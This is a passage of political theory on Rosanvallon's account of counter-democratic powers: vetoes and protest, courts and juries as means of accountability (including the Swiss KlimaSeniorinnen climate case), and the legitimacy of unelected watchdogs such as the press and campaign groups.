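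Suppose that the city in the incinerator case now has three plans for its rubbish, and that 100 residents have views on them. Forty want a recycling plant, 35 want a new landfill site, and 25 want a smaller incinerator. Each resident opposes the other two plans, so 60 oppose the recycling plant, 65 the landfill site and 75 the incinerator. A majority could therefore block any of the plans. If opponents defeat all three, the city will go on using its old dump, which none of the 100 asked for.

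So a veto removes an option without choosing among those left. It also hides information that would help someone choose. Imagine that the 25 supporters of the incinerator dislike the landfill site a little less than the recycling plant. In a vote between those two, the landfill site would win by 60 to 40. If they preferred the recycling plant instead, it would win by 65 to 35. But the marches against each plan would be the same size in both cases, because marching against a plan doesn't show what a person would accept instead. To find that out, the council has to ask a different question or negotiate with people who can speak for each group.

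Refusing is harder in practice than in the example, where the 100 residents give up nothing. Real opponents have to give up a Saturday or a day's pay, and many who dislike a plan will decide to live with it, so refusals add up only among people who care enough to act.

### Silence as consent

If the people's power is the power to refuse, a government may treat their silence as agreement, much as the medieval writers did. Rosanvallon calls this weak democracy. His clearest example is the tacit election, which Britain introduced in 1872. When only one candidate stands for a seat, that candidate wins without a vote. Any other eligible citizen could have forced a contest by standing, so in a sense everyone has consented.

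Citizens' silence about a decision is weak evidence that they approve of it. Rosanvallon notes that people may keep quiet because the matter seems too small to bother with, or because they do not think they could argue with officials on equal terms. Silence is good evidence of approval only when people knew about the decision and could have resisted it without too much hardship.

### Two French protests

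In early 2006 the French government created an employment contract that let firms dismiss workers under 26 without giving a reason during their first two years. Students and unions marched and went on strike, and in April the government withdrew it. *World Protests* (Ortiz, Burke and colleagues, 2022), a global survey, lists this protest as a success. The case fits Rosanvallon's account well, since students and trade unionists did not need a shared policy on youth unemployment to agree that the contract should be withdrawn.

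By contrast, protests did not stop France's 2023 pension reform. It raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64 and brought forward the date by which people would need 43 years of contributions for a full pension, according to an essay in the London Review of Books (2023). Protests began on 19 January. Turnout estimates reached 3.5 million on the largest days, according to storialavoro.it's *Al presente 35*, though the figures were always disputed. For 13 April, the police counted 380,000 people and the unions 1.5 million. Hans Lucas' *Révolte mon amour*, a photographer's account of the movement, reports that the unions also called for blockades of ports, roads and refineries and kept the support of between two-thirds and three-quarters of the public.

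On 16 March the government used Article 49.3 of the constitution, which allows it to pass a bill without a vote unless the National Assembly brings the government down. A cross-party motion of no confidence narrowly failed. Daily Sabah's *Top French court upholds Macron's pension reform* reports that a majority of deputies opposed the law or the way it was passed, but too few were willing to bring down the government over it. Article 49.3 made it harder for their objections to add up to a veto, because deputies could block the bill only by bringing down the government. The procedure also worked a little like a tacit election, since the bill became law unless enough deputies acted to stop it. In April the Constitutional Council struck out six lesser measures, upheld the new retirement age, and rejected a request for a referendum.

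In Montesquieu's terms, the Assembly and the Council had the faculty to prevent and the marchers did not. Rosanvallon counts both vetoes and street protests as prevention, but a crowd cannot annul a law. It can only make continuing more damaging for the government, which then decides whether to accept the damage. Two cases are not enough to show what makes a government give in. One possible reason for the difference is that President Emmanuel Macron, like the mayor in his last term, had less to fear from voters, because he was in his second consecutive term and could not stand in the next election.

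Protest can also affect a law before anyone drafts it. La Grande Conversation's *Aux origines du fiasco politique* (2023) points out that the 2014 pension law avoided changing the retirement age and mainly lengthened the contribution period, partly to make it less obvious that people would have to work longer. No earlier pension law met protests as intense as those of 2023, though the essay warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the reform's content from that of a more polarised political climate. Still, if governments write laws to avoid opposition they expect, counting only the laws that protesters have defeated will miss some of their influence.

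### What Rosanvallon said in 2023

Macron defended the law on 22 March by saying that it had followed a "democratic path", beginning with months of consultation. He said the unions were legitimate but had proposed nothing. Gourgues (2023), in *Les faux-semblants de la participation*, wonders in passing whether the unions might have made proposals during those months.

By then Rosanvallon had already answered the claim about legitimacy. In *Le débat sur la réforme des retraites est le signe d'un ébranlement*, an interview with Chemin (2023) for *Le Monde*, he said the word has two meanings. Procedural legitimacy comes from following the law, and nobody could deny that Macron had it. Social or moral legitimacy comes from being seen as just and in the general interest, and critics thought the reform lacked it. In *Counter-Democracy* he had mostly treated this second kind as a matter of trust.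 He added that election victories had become a weaker argument for any particular policy, because margins were small and many people vote in the second round of a presidential election to keep the other candidate out. He also described a march as a form of representation in its own right, since it makes part of the people visible.

His language became stronger as the crisis went on. In an interview from around the eleventh day of protest (Blin, *Emmanuel Macron se barricade dans le château fort de sa position statutaire*), he accused the president of barricading himself in the fortress of his legal position. Giudicelli (2023), in *Loi retraites, une analyse constitutionnelle critique*, quotes him calling the crisis France's most serious since the Algerian conflict and says he is usually measured.

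But Rosanvallon did not support every refusal. He told Chemin that the left-wing party La France insoumise had used the opposition's rights in parliament in a "caricaturally negative" way. He also doubted that a referendum was a good way to set the retirement age. Voters can decide whether to allow same-sex marriage, because a yes can take effect as it stands. The retirement age, he argued, is tied to working conditions and to who pays, and a referendum fixes the terms of the question in advance. Parliamentary debate exists to adjust such things together.

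Rosanvallon's caution about referendums is easier to defend than his use of social legitimacy. According to Daily Sabah, two out of three voters opposed the reform, but this does not mean that they agreed on another way to pay for pensions. If a plan loses its social legitimacy whenever most people reject it, then all three plans in the example of the city's rubbish are illegitimate, and so is keeping the old dump. His standard is whether people see a plan as just, and they may do so even if they would have chosen a different one. A supporter of the recycling plant might think the landfill site is a fair result of a fair debate. To know whether the pension reform failed by that standard, pollsters would have to ask people whether they thought it was just, as well as whether they opposed it.

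### How often protest works

Ortiz and colleagues tried to measure the success of protests. They searched news reports, mainly in six languages, for protests in 101 countries between 2006 and 2020, and found 906 movements or campaigns. They counted each year in which a campaign was active as a separate event, for a total of 2,809. They found "some kind of demonstrable achievement" in 42 percent of protests, meaning any response from the protesters' opponents or from society that at least partly met the demands.

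The share of protests that achieved something depended a good deal on the target. It was 51 percent for protests against local governments, 46 percent for those against companies and employers, 43 percent for those against national governments, 29 percent for those against inequality, and 16 percent for those against the G20 group of large economies. It also varied by method, from 75 percent when merchants closed their shops to 63 percent for boycotts and 31 percent for banging pots. Protesters may well do best when they can withhold something their opponents need, but merchants may also choose to strike when they have a modest demand and a good chance of winning.

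The 42 percent figure is generous. It includes partial successes, such as a worldwide campaign against genetically modified crops that succeeded in Mexico but failed in other countries. Ortiz and colleagues also count some changes in public debate, such as the attention Occupy Wall Street drew to inequality. Newspapers are more likely to report large protests than small ones that came to nothing, and the old local reports that might correct this are hard to find online. Unlike the randomised trials of audits, the survey also cannot show what governments would have done without the protests.

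A stricter test gives a much lower figure. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American research institute, found that fewer than one in six major antigovernment protests in 2022 led the government to modify the policy concerned. This covers one year and one kind of protest, so it does not contradict the other figure. Carnegie explains the low rate by what the protests were about. About half had economic causes, and many concerned the price of food and fuel, for which governments had no clear solution. A government can withdraw a bill if protesters demand it, but it does not control the world price of wheat.

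Neither source directly tests whether blocking a decision is easier than winning a positive demand. Ortiz and colleagues report that concrete demands are easier to win than changes to a whole system, but their examples of concrete demands include higher wages in Bangladesh as well as the halting of a dam in India. The advantage that Rosanvallon sees in refusal may therefore apply to any demand definite enough that everyone can tell when it has been met.

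### When citizens win something new

Schmitter thinks that Rosanvallon has generalised from France, where civil society is fairly weak and entrenched interests are very good at stopping reform. He argues that citizens' groups elsewhere in Western Europe and in North America have helped to bring about new policies on women's rights, the environment and racial discrimination, and that dissidents in Eastern Europe helped to build democracies. He adds that many of the same groups did not try to stop governments from deregulating and privatising, so they have not been especially negative even when they had policies to oppose.

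These examples count against the claim that organised citizens can now only say no, but less against the narrower claim that saying no is easier, since the campaigns Schmitter has in mind often took decades. Rosanvallon could reply that the Eastern European dissidents belong to the age of critical sovereignty, which he agrees was constructive. The environmental and women's movements are harder for him to explain, because they kept winning new laws during the years when he thinks refusal no longer came with a programme.

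His own history of the labour movement suggests how refusal can lead to something new. A strike is a purely negative method, since workers simply stop work, but they can use it to demand a wage nobody has paid them before. The French socialist Jean Jaurès wanted to turn the workers' "formidable negative power" into a positive one by winning elections, and unions did something similar through bargaining. Rosanvallon notes that social-democratic governments gave their opponents an implicit veto over the policies those opponents most disliked, which made it worth negotiating with them beforehand. For this to work, the people who refuse need representatives who can say what would satisfy them and can promise that their opposition will then end. The unions of 2023 could probably have done both, but the government would not move on the retirement age. The homeowners, environmentalists and taxpayers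 who defeated the incinerator have nobody who could make such a promise for all of them.

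## Judgment: how trials, juries and courts hold power to account

A trial has to settle who was right, whereas protesters can force a government to drop a plan without anyone having to settle that question. Rosanvallon calls judgment a "radical extension" of oversight because it turns a suspicion into a definite conclusion.

### Why people turn to courts

In many countries, courts now deal with matters that people once left to elections and parliaments, a trend scholars call the judicialization of politics. Rosanvallon attributes this partly to the difficulty of finding out who made a decision. A ministry, two agencies and a consulting firm may all have contributed to a failed policy. Voters can punish only the minister, who may have changed jobs by then, while a court can summon the others and ask what they knew and did. Constitutions also matter. The French president is in practice unaccountable,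 and Italian judges gained political power because the country's politicians failed to regulate themselves. Rosanvallon argues that people look for a guilty party when they see no political accountability.

Rosanvallon offers little evidence of how many people feel this way. Schmitter, who finds judgment the least convincing of the three powers, thinks litigation has grown because contracts and public policies have become more complicated, which gives people more to sue each other about. Both explanations may be true, but only Rosanvallon's would make the courts a substitute for elections.

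### Voting and judging

An election is mostly about the future, and it decides many things at once. A voter who thinks the mayor takes bribes but runs the schools well has only one ballot for both opinions. A trial concerns a past act, which the court can judge separately. Courts and voters can therefore reach opposite results without contradicting each other. Voters in France and the United States have re-elected politicians whom courts had convicted of corruption. Rosanvallon says these politicians had generally handed out favours. Their voters could accept that a politician was guilty and still think he had served them well.

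Candidates for office often gain from being vague, but the parties to a court case must justify what they did, under rules neither side controls, and can't choose the questions. Judges often have to give reasons for their decisions too, while voters don't have to explain their votes. Rosanvallon admits that real trials often fall short of this, but he thinks many citizens still believe politicians can escape punishment more easily at the polls than in court.

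A court also has to reach a decision. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent or obscure can be prosecuted, whereas politicians can put off a difficult choice, such as a pension reform, for years without committing an offence.

Most courtroom plans from the French Revolution included a large area for the public, while plans for parliamentary chambers put spectators in a secondary gallery. Spectators at a trial may not speak, but they can hear both sides of the same argument, which voters seldom do during a campaign.

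Unlike elections, which are held on fixed dates, a trial starts when somebody brings a charge. One person or a small group that would lose any vote can do this, and in court their argument should matter more than their numbers. Rosanvallon therefore describes the trial as a kind of compensation for minorities. The compensation is limited, because a lawsuit takes money and legal advice, and courts decide whose complaints they will hear.

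One American procedure, the recall, falls between the two. Citizens who collect enough signatures can force a vote on whether to remove an official. A 1917 petition against the mayor of Oakland accused him of incompetence, insulting citizens, buying an $85 chair and having "no constructive ideas". Rosanvallon says recall voters act as judges, though he calls the procedure a degraded hybrid. By his own criteria, it looks more like an ordinary vote. The petition resembles an indictment, but nobody has to prove the charges, and voters can remove an official because they dislike his party.

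### Trials of officials in Athens and England

Athenian democracy relied on courts as much as on its assembly. Juries of 201, 401 or 501 citizens, chosen by lot, spent most of their time judging the conduct of officials and the decisions of political bodies, while private disputes mainly went to arbitration. Any citizen could denounce an official before the assembly, and historians have counted about 130 such cases between 492 and 322 BCE. Military commanders were frequent targets. In 406 BCE generals were tried for failing to rescue the wounded and recover the dead after the naval battle at Arginusae, even though they had won it.

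Another procedure, the *graphe paronomon*, let any citizen challenge a decree of the assembly as unconstitutional or harmful to the city. The man who had proposed the decree then stood trial. Jurors could overturn a decree the assembly had approved, sometimes unanimously, on the theory that a clever speaker had misled the citizens. Prosecutors tended to allege treason or corruption when the facts suggested something less serious, and Rosanvallon accepts that some criticism of the system as demagogic is fair.

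In England, Parliament used trials to gain control over ministers whom the king had appointed. The House of Commons first impeached an official in 1376, when it accused Lord Latimer and several London merchants of fraud. The procedure later lapsed, and the jurist Edward Coke revived it in the 1620s. It served his purposes best in 1624, against the Lord Treasurer, Lionel Cranfield. The charges included taking public funds for himself and authorising monopolies, but the real aim was to remove a minister whom the king still trusted and the Commons no longer did. Coke was careful not to attack the king. He argued that if the king tried his own ministers he would be both judge and party, so Parliament ought to try them in the king's name.

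Once Parliament could dismiss a government through a vote of no confidence, it needed impeachment much less. Ministers no longer risked execution, and members of Parliament no longer had to present a bad policy as a crime. Rosanvallon concludes that modern political responsibility grew out of criminal trials. If he is right about judicialization, citizens in some countries are now turning back to criminal charges because political responsibility has stopped working.

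### Juries as lawmakers

Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet recommended juries because twelve people who discuss the facts are less likely to make a mistake than one judge. Others came to value them as a form of self-government. In France under the July Monarchy (1830–48), more men could sit on a jury than could vote, and republicans campaigned with the slogan that every juror should have the vote.

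These jurors influenced the law without the power to write it, which is why Rosanvallon calls them "almost legislators". In the first decades of the nineteenth century, nearly 40 percent of French trials for violent crime ended in acquittal. Juries were lenient towards crimes of passion and much harsher on crimes against property. A juror who thought the penalty too severe for the offence could do little except acquit a guilty person. In 1832 the legislature responded by letting juries find "mitigating circumstances", which allowed a sentence below the legal minimum. By 1840 about 68 percent of verdicts in the criminal courts mentioned them.

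Rosanvallon says the juries had subverted the reform, but it might be fairer to say they had won, since they could now get the milder sentences they wanted without acquitting defendants. Governments did not always give way. An 1894 law moved a range of offences to courts without juries, and acquittals for them fell sharply.

How admirable this power seems depends a good deal on the case. American juries refused to enforce laws that required the return of fugitive slaves. French juries often acquitted deceived wives and abandoned mistresses who had committed murder, while onlookers applauded. An acquittal alone does not show whether the jurors rejected the law, pitied the defendant or doubted the evidence. Observers have to guess at the reason, as they do with a march against a plan, and they need many verdicts before they can guess well.

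Some organisations use the courts to change the law by choosing cases that could set a precedent. French unions did this with labour law, and the American Civil Liberties Union employed fifty lawyers for such work when Rosanvallon was writing. He calls these litigants "shadow legislators". They want judges to explain their decisions, because other courts can then apply the same reasoning.

### The Swiss climate case

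An association of older Swiss women, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, brought one of the most important recent cases of this kind. It had 2,500 members with an average age of 73, according to TRT World's *Europe's top court condemns Switzerland in landmark climate ruling*. The association argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy could seriously harm its members' health. The women asked the Swiss authorities to do more, then sued in two federal courts, which never ruled on the substance of their complaint. The association and four individual women then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

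On 9 April 2024, the court ruled by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life (*Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, European Court of Human Rights, 2024). It also ruled unanimously that Switzerland had denied the association access to a court. According to the official summary of the judgment, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024), the right to private and family life includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change. Switzerland had fallen short because it had not put a figure on how much greenhouse gas it could emit, through a carbon budget (a limit on total future emissions) or by any other method, and because it had been slow and inconsistent in making the necessary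 laws.

The judges rejected the four women's own complaints because individuals have to meet an especially high threshold to count as victims of climate change. They accepted the complaint that the association brought on behalf of its members. This distinction stops people from suing in the name of the general public just because they object to a climate policy. It also gives people who can organise and pay for an association a much better chance of a hearing than someone acting alone.

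The court ordered Switzerland to pay the association 80,000 euros. It left the choice of further measures to the Swiss authorities, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 governments of the Council of Europe. The verdict could not be appealed, so it was final in Rosanvallon's sense, but the argument over what it required continued for at least two and a half years.

Switzerland's revised CO2 Act, with climate targets and measures up to 2030, came into force in January 2025. In March, the Committee took note of the Act in the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), but asked Switzerland to show that its method met the court's requirements. It also rejected the government's request to close the case, according to e-mc2.gr's *Switzerland told it must do better on climate*. In September, in a second Council of Europe decision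 of the same title (2025), the Committee "strongly welcomed" the new legal framework and noted that Switzerland had now quantified its future emissions by a method it had chosen. It kept the case open and invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor its climate policy.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, announced on 30 September 2026 that it would not create one. Boillet and Blattner's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2026) describes the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began with the judgment. On 4 December the Committee found that Switzerland risked missing its 2030 emissions target and asked how the country planned to meet it. Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz* reports that the Committee also wanted details of how Switzerland would instead monitor its policy by strengthening existing instruments. The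 Committee will return to the case by December 2027, according to RFJ's *Aînées pour le climat* (2026).

In Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), the association and Greenpeace took the December decision as a clear finding that Switzerland was not complying. That slightly overstates the decision, since the Committee also welcomed an outside expert report that Switzerland had commissioned on its climate policy. It is hard to say how much the judgment has changed that policy. The April 2024 judgment describes the CO2 Act and the newer Climate Act, so Switzerland already had some climate legislation and might have passed some of the later measures anyway.

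The procedural effects are easier to see. The Swiss government has had to answer specific questions in public, at reviews it tried to end. Campaigners can submit their own evidence, because the Committee takes information from civil society as well as from governments (Council of Europe, *Implementing the European Court's judgments*, 2025). The association has used this to propose a way of calculating a fair carbon budget. Its members were watching the government before they sued, but they can now measure its actions against a legal duty.

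### Cases that nobody sees

Schmitter thinks Rosanvallon exaggerates the courtroom's importance as a public stage. He suspects that the usual trend is away from public trials, with more cases ending in out-of-court settlements that nobody witnesses, more disputes going to private arbitration, and jury trials becoming rarer and less important. He gives no figures, but if he is right, Rosanvallon's comparison with voting is much weaker, since a settlement has no audience and usually no finding about who did wrong.

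A defender of Rosanvallon could answer that most of these cases would never have held anyone in power to account. If two companies settle a dispute over a late delivery, the public loses very little. Rosanvallon is interested in exemplary cases, and a few of them can set a standard for many people who never go to court.

This works as long as the important cases reach a verdict, which depends largely on who brings them. If the rival bidder for the incinerator accepts a payment from the city and agrees to keep quiet, he gets what he wanted, but residents will never learn whether the councillor's old job corrupted the tender. An AI developer sued by a customer can try to end the case in the same way. The KlimaSeniorinnen would have been harder to buy off, because they wanted a change in national policy, and 80,000 euros shared among 2,500 members comes to 32 euros each. Schmitter's objection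 is therefore stronger against cases brought mainly for money than against those an organisation brings to obtain a public ruling.

### Judges and elected majorities

Critics of "government by judges" worry instead that courts overrule the people's elected representatives. The Strasbourg judges partly avoided this. They didn't strike down any Swiss law and gave the state wide discretion over how to cut emissions, so the Federal Council could reject a climate council and propose something else.

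The judges had good reason not to decide how Switzerland should limit its emissions. A trial suits a question with two sides, such as whether a state had a duty and failed to meet it. Climate policy also affects farmers, drivers, tenants and taxpayers, most of whom are not parties to the case, and a policy that helps one group may hurt another. A court can find that Switzerland must limit its emissions without knowing whether a fuel tax would be fairer than a subsidy for new heating. Elected politicians are better placed to bargain over that choice and revise it if it turns out badly. But when a court leaves more of the decision to them, its verdict guarantees less to the people who won the case.

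The court allowed states much less discretion over aims. If a Swiss majority chose to do nothing about climate change, Switzerland would now be breaking the Convention, so the critics have a point here. The Athenians could say that jurors who annulled a decree were citizens correcting other citizens, but the Strasbourg judges were not drawn by lot from the Swiss population. The judges' defenders have to rely on impartiality, which Rosanvallon treats as a separate source of legitimacy, and on the judges' ability to consider interests that elections leave out. The judges stressed that generations must share the burden of climate change, and some of the people who will bear it are too young to vote.

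Judges may also find it hard to separate aims from means. In January 2026 the Hague District Court applied the Strasbourg ruling to a claim by Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It ordered the Netherlands to put absolute emissions targets into national law within eighteen months. According to Mondaq's *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute*, the court answered the objection that this was parliament's job by saying that Dutch judges may not order the state to enact specific legislation in detail, and that this order left the details open. But members of a parliament who must legislate a target by a fixed date may feel they have little left to decide. The Dutch state has announced an appeal, and a ruling is unlikely before the end of 2027.

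## By what right unelected watchdogs act

The public did not elect the Strasbourg judges, but European governments set up their court by treaty. Newspapers and campaign groups usually have no such official mandate. On 16 March 1866 Adolphe Granier de Cassagnac, one of the chief ideologues of Napoleon III's regime, used this against the French press. He said that every proper public power received its authority from the constitution and had defined limits, while newspapers had no limits and answered only to themselves. They tried to sway elections, debates and acts of government, he argued, without a right to take part in any of them. He had already written in 1860 that a newspaper was a capitalist company that bought itself "a pack of talented writers".

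Rosanvallon takes this attack seriously because it used democratic arguments. Napoleon III had seized power in a coup in 1851, but he restored the vote to all men, so his supporters could say that he had the people's authority and the newspapers did not. The question had hardly come up during the Revolution, when Marat told the Paris Commune that he was the eye of the people and its representatives were at best their little finger. France then had no settled system of universal suffrage that anyone could cite against him for being unelected.

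The republicans who opposed Napoleon III denounced his coup and his censorship, but they never really answered Granier, because they agreed with him that the people had a single will and that voting expressed it. They could therefore defend a free press as a liberty but had no reason to give it political standing. Rosanvallon thinks this explains why the French remained suspicious of associations long afterwards. In the twentieth century the German theorist Carl Schmitt, who wanted a state united behind a leader, also condemned what he called "indirect powers".

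Granier's argument has a weakness whatever theory of legitimacy one accepts, because a newspaper can't pass a law or arrest anyone. It influences an election by persuading voters, and they can hardly judge a government if they hear only the government's account of itself. But his complaint about ownership still has force if a few rich people decide what everyone else reads. Critics now make a similar complaint about campaign groups, as *The Economist* did in 2000 when it asked, "Who elected Oxfam?"

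### Three kinds of legitimacy

Rosanvallon gives his own answer in *Legitimacy conflicts*, the fourth chapter of *Counter-Democracy*. He concedes that an association that does useful work, such as a food bank, has a kind of practical legitimacy, but says this gives it no political standing. Political legitimacy requires what he calls generality, meaning that a person or body can claim to stand for everyone, not just some group. He finds three sources of it: numbers, impartiality and universal values.

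| Kind of legitimacy | What makes it general | Who can have it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-procedural | By convention, a majority counts as if everyone had agreed | Winners under universal suffrage | A mayor who won 52 percent of the vote |
| Through impartiality | The body is equally distant from all the parties | Courts and independent authorities | An audit agency that picks towns by lottery |
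| Substantial | Everyone can recognise the values or reasons behind it | Various private authorities, including charities and religious bodies | A charity that exposes torture in prisons |

Elections give every citizen a share of control over the government, while impartiality prevents anyone from controlling the court. Substantial legitimacy is the oldest kind and originally came from the ruler's place in a sacred order. Philosophers of natural rights gave it a secular form in the seventeenth century. Impartiality developed from the medieval idea of the ruler as a judge. Granier mistook the most recent kind of legitimacy, which comes from universal suffrage, for the only kind.

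Rosanvallon thinks that substantial legitimacy has become more important for two reasons. When a privileged few ruled everyone else, the majority could plausibly stand for the whole people, but now minorities are often the ones oppressed. Elections also settle less than they did when disciplined parties offered voters clear programmes. A fairly elected government may still have to show that each policy serves the common good, and watchdogs test whether it does.

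An independent police commission can claim impartiality, but a campaign group takes sides, so it usually has to appeal to values. Rosanvallon adds an argument about representation to defend the press. Public opinion has no visible form until a newspaper, a poll or a march gives it one, but it is always more varied than any of these can show, and nobody may claim to be its only voice. He contrasts the newspapers of the Revolution, which disagreed with one another, with the patriotic societies, which disciplined their members and eventually replaced the society they claimed to serve. This argument defends a varied press better than it defends any particular newspaper. If three companies owned every newspaper in the country, Granier's complaint about capital would still need an answer.

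The appeal to values works best when the wrong is clear. Almost everyone agrees that guards should not torture prisoners, so a charity that exposes torture has a strong claim to speak for everyone. Almost everyone also wants clean air, but people disagree about how much they would pay for it, so a group that demands a particular emissions limit can't base its authority on general agreement, even if it has the better argument.

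### Legitimate or only trusted

In the fourth chapter, Rosanvallon treats concern for the common good as a kind of legitimacy. This is hard to reconcile with the book's introduction, where he assigns that concern to trust and calls legitimacy "a strictly procedural fact" that comes purely from voting.

Suppose a newspaper reveals that a mayor gave a contract to a friend. By the introduction's definition of legitimacy, the mayor loses trust but keeps his full right to govern. The newspaper doesn't need to be elected or otherwise legitimate, because it claims no authority over him and is only using a freedom that everybody has. The drawback is that watchdogs can't create legitimacy by this definition either. If a general seized the town hall and let reporters read every file, and they found nothing wrong, residents might come to trust him, but he would have no more right to govern than on the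 day he seized it.

Under the fourth chapter's definition, the newspaper can show that the contract is illegitimate even though the mayor won fairly, and the newspaper has some legitimacy of its own. That legitimacy gives its criticism more weight but also makes the mandate objection reasonable. If a newspaper claims standing because it serves the common good, readers may ask whether it does and who pays for it. The mayor still has his votes, and although Rosanvallon says that a hierarchy emerges among the three kinds of legitimacy, he does not say which should win when they conflict.

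The general does slightly better on this definition, since his decisions might gain some substantial legitimacy if they were fair and served everyone. But the reporters would have supplied only evidence that the decisions were fair, not the legitimacy itself, and they could just as well have found the decisions unfair.

The two definitions fit together better if the introduction is about the right to hold office and the fourth chapter is about particular decisions. Rosanvallon observes that the gap between the two has grown, and in 2023 he separated Macron's legal authority from the standing of the pension reform in much the same way. Some difficulty remains, because he also writes that the watchdogs have more legitimacy than in the past, and they would have none if legitimacy came only from voting.

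He developed the broader view in *Democratic Legitimacy* (English edition 2011). Its introduction, *The decentering of democracies*, describes how people lost faith between 1890 and 1920 that majority rule would produce government in the general interest. States then built up professional administrations, which gave democracies a second source of legitimacy besides elections. Rosanvallon argues that as this arrangement declined too, other sources became more important. He keeps impartiality from the earlier scheme and adds reflexivity and proximity. A constitutional court provides reflexivity when it makes a majority consider principles it might have ignored, and officials earn proximity by paying attention to people's particular circumstances. These ideas mostly concern public institutions and officials, so they help justify an audit commission more than a campaign group.

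### Oversight before elections

Rosanvallon's history casts doubt on Granier's assumption that elections came first and that any other check on government had to be authorized through them. In some towns of medieval Auvergne, the guilds' quarrel with the aldermen ended with ordinary residents gaining the right to examine the accounts. In rural communities, officials might be chosen by lot, by rotation, by election or by their predecessors. Almost everywhere they had to report to the assembled residents, and the rules for public audits were usually much stricter than those for appointments. Rosanvallon concludes that oversight was "the true test of legitimacy".

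Ming China had no elections, but its censors, known as *yanguan* or "officials who speak out", challenged imperial policy during the great evaluations. Their work included checking the regime's excesses. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese Republic, later proposed making surveillance a separate branch of government, alongside Montesquieu's legislature, executive and courts.

"Before elections" is not quite accurate, since some of these villages elected their officials, though universal suffrage came later. The history shows that people without a vote can treat oversight as a test of their rulers, but it doesn't show that anyone may carry out the test. The Ming censors held their posts under the emperor. The guild members lived in the town whose accounts they wanted to see, and their claim rested on how the aldermen's conduct affected them. A campaign group based in another country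 has no official post and, in many cases, no personal stake.

### Citizens as editors

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason why a critic of government might need no mandate. He rejects the idea that democracy exists to carry out the people's collective will. He thinks it should make government follow the considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to public decisions. These include general prosperity and complaints such as "this plan will make life harder for those of us in rural areas", but not "this plan will make my friends rich".

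Such a government can go wrong in two ways. It may overlook a policy that these shared considerations support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that they don't support, which he calls a false positive. Elections help with the first problem because candidates compete to find policies that people will like. They are worse at preventing the second. A majority may vote for its own interest at everyone else's expense, or well-connected people may get what they want because nobody sees what they are doing. So people also need courts, tribunals and ombudsmen through which they can contest a decision after politicians have made it.

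Citizens therefore write the law collectively, through their representatives, and edit it as individuals. A newspaper editor rejects or amends some articles, and reporters cut other passages themselves because they expect her to object. She is also partly responsible for what she prints unchanged, since she could have stopped it. Pettit thinks citizens can control government in all three ways. The third is the least convincing, because silence is weak evidence of consent.

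On Pettit's view, a citizen doesn't need votes to challenge a bad law, just as an editor doesn't need readers to elect her before she strikes out a false sentence. This answers Granier better than Rosanvallon's appeal to values does, because the critic need not claim to speak for everyone. But a citizen has less power than an editor, who can reject an article on her own authority. Citizens can only present objections for someone else to decide on, since millions of them disagree and could hardly each have the power to reject a law. Pettit wants the people who hear these objections to be independent of elected politicians.

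Pettit also knows that challenges can serve narrow interests. If a new airport would help a million people a little and harm a thousand people a lot, the thousand will find it easier to organise. Even an accurate story can mislead. In the 1988 American presidential campaign, George Bush attacked his opponent Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a terrible crime by a prisoner on furlough from the state. Yet the state's crime figures still compared well with those elsewhere. Pettit would prefer an independent commission to weigh the costs and benefits of sentencing, so that one horrifying case does not decide the policy.

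Rosanvallon says in a footnote that his conclusion is close to Pettit's, but he disagrees with him about distrust. Pettit thinks that people can watch officials closely and still trust them, as long as they expect a great deal of them. Rosanvallon considers this perhaps the weakest part of Pettit's argument, though it seems reasonable in ordinary life, where a good editor checks the work of reporters she trusts. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, a handout for a 2025 lecture, Pettit defines democracy by the goal of giving ordinary people power, not by elections, and notes that the purely electoral sense of the word dates only from the mid-nineteenth century. Granier was therefore relying on a fairly new idea of democracy as well as the newest kind of legitimacy.

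### Acting for people who cannot punish

Many people with good reason to challenge a decision have no means of doing so. Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, addresses this problem in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). On the usual account, holding someone accountable includes imposing a sanction if they fail in their obligations without a good excuse, which weak people can seldom do to strong ones. Rubenstein proposes a substitute she calls surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts in place of the weaker people.

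Rubenstein thinks that surrogate accountability gives people some of the benefits of the ordinary kind, and even a few that the ordinary kind lacks, but that it is usually worse. The Ugandan clinics suggest why. Patients could not dismiss a nurse who sold the clinic's drugs, but a foreign charity might have punished the nurse on their behalf by cutting off the clinic's funding. But the patients might have preferred to keep the clinic open, even with some of its drugs stolen, and the charity could have made the decision without asking them.

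Something similar can happen in schemes to protect workers' rights in poorer countries. According to *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance*, most of these schemes rely to some extent on consumers and activists to hold decision-makers accountable on the workers' behalf. In some cases, the workers do not seem to have welcomed the resulting policies.

Rubenstein returned to such groups in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), which takes up *The Economist*'s question about Oxfam. Many democratic theorists describe international charities as unelected representatives of the poor. The charities mostly deny it. In one survey, fewer than 10 percent of organisations claimed to speak for poorer countries or for campaign groups based there. Rubenstein thinks they do sometimes act as representatives, but that they shouldn't be judged mainly on that basis, since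 an organisation can easily reply that it never claimed to represent anyone. She argues that advocacy groups often have power somewhat like a government's, and that people should ask whether they misuse it.

One of Rubenstein's cases is a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial law, that required companies to show that their minerals did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two campaign groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write it. Critics warned that mining companies would leave and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their work, and Rubenstein thinks this largely happened. Congolese organisations estimated that the law had seriously harmed between 5 and 12 million people, including the miners' dependents. ENOUGH disputed such assessments.

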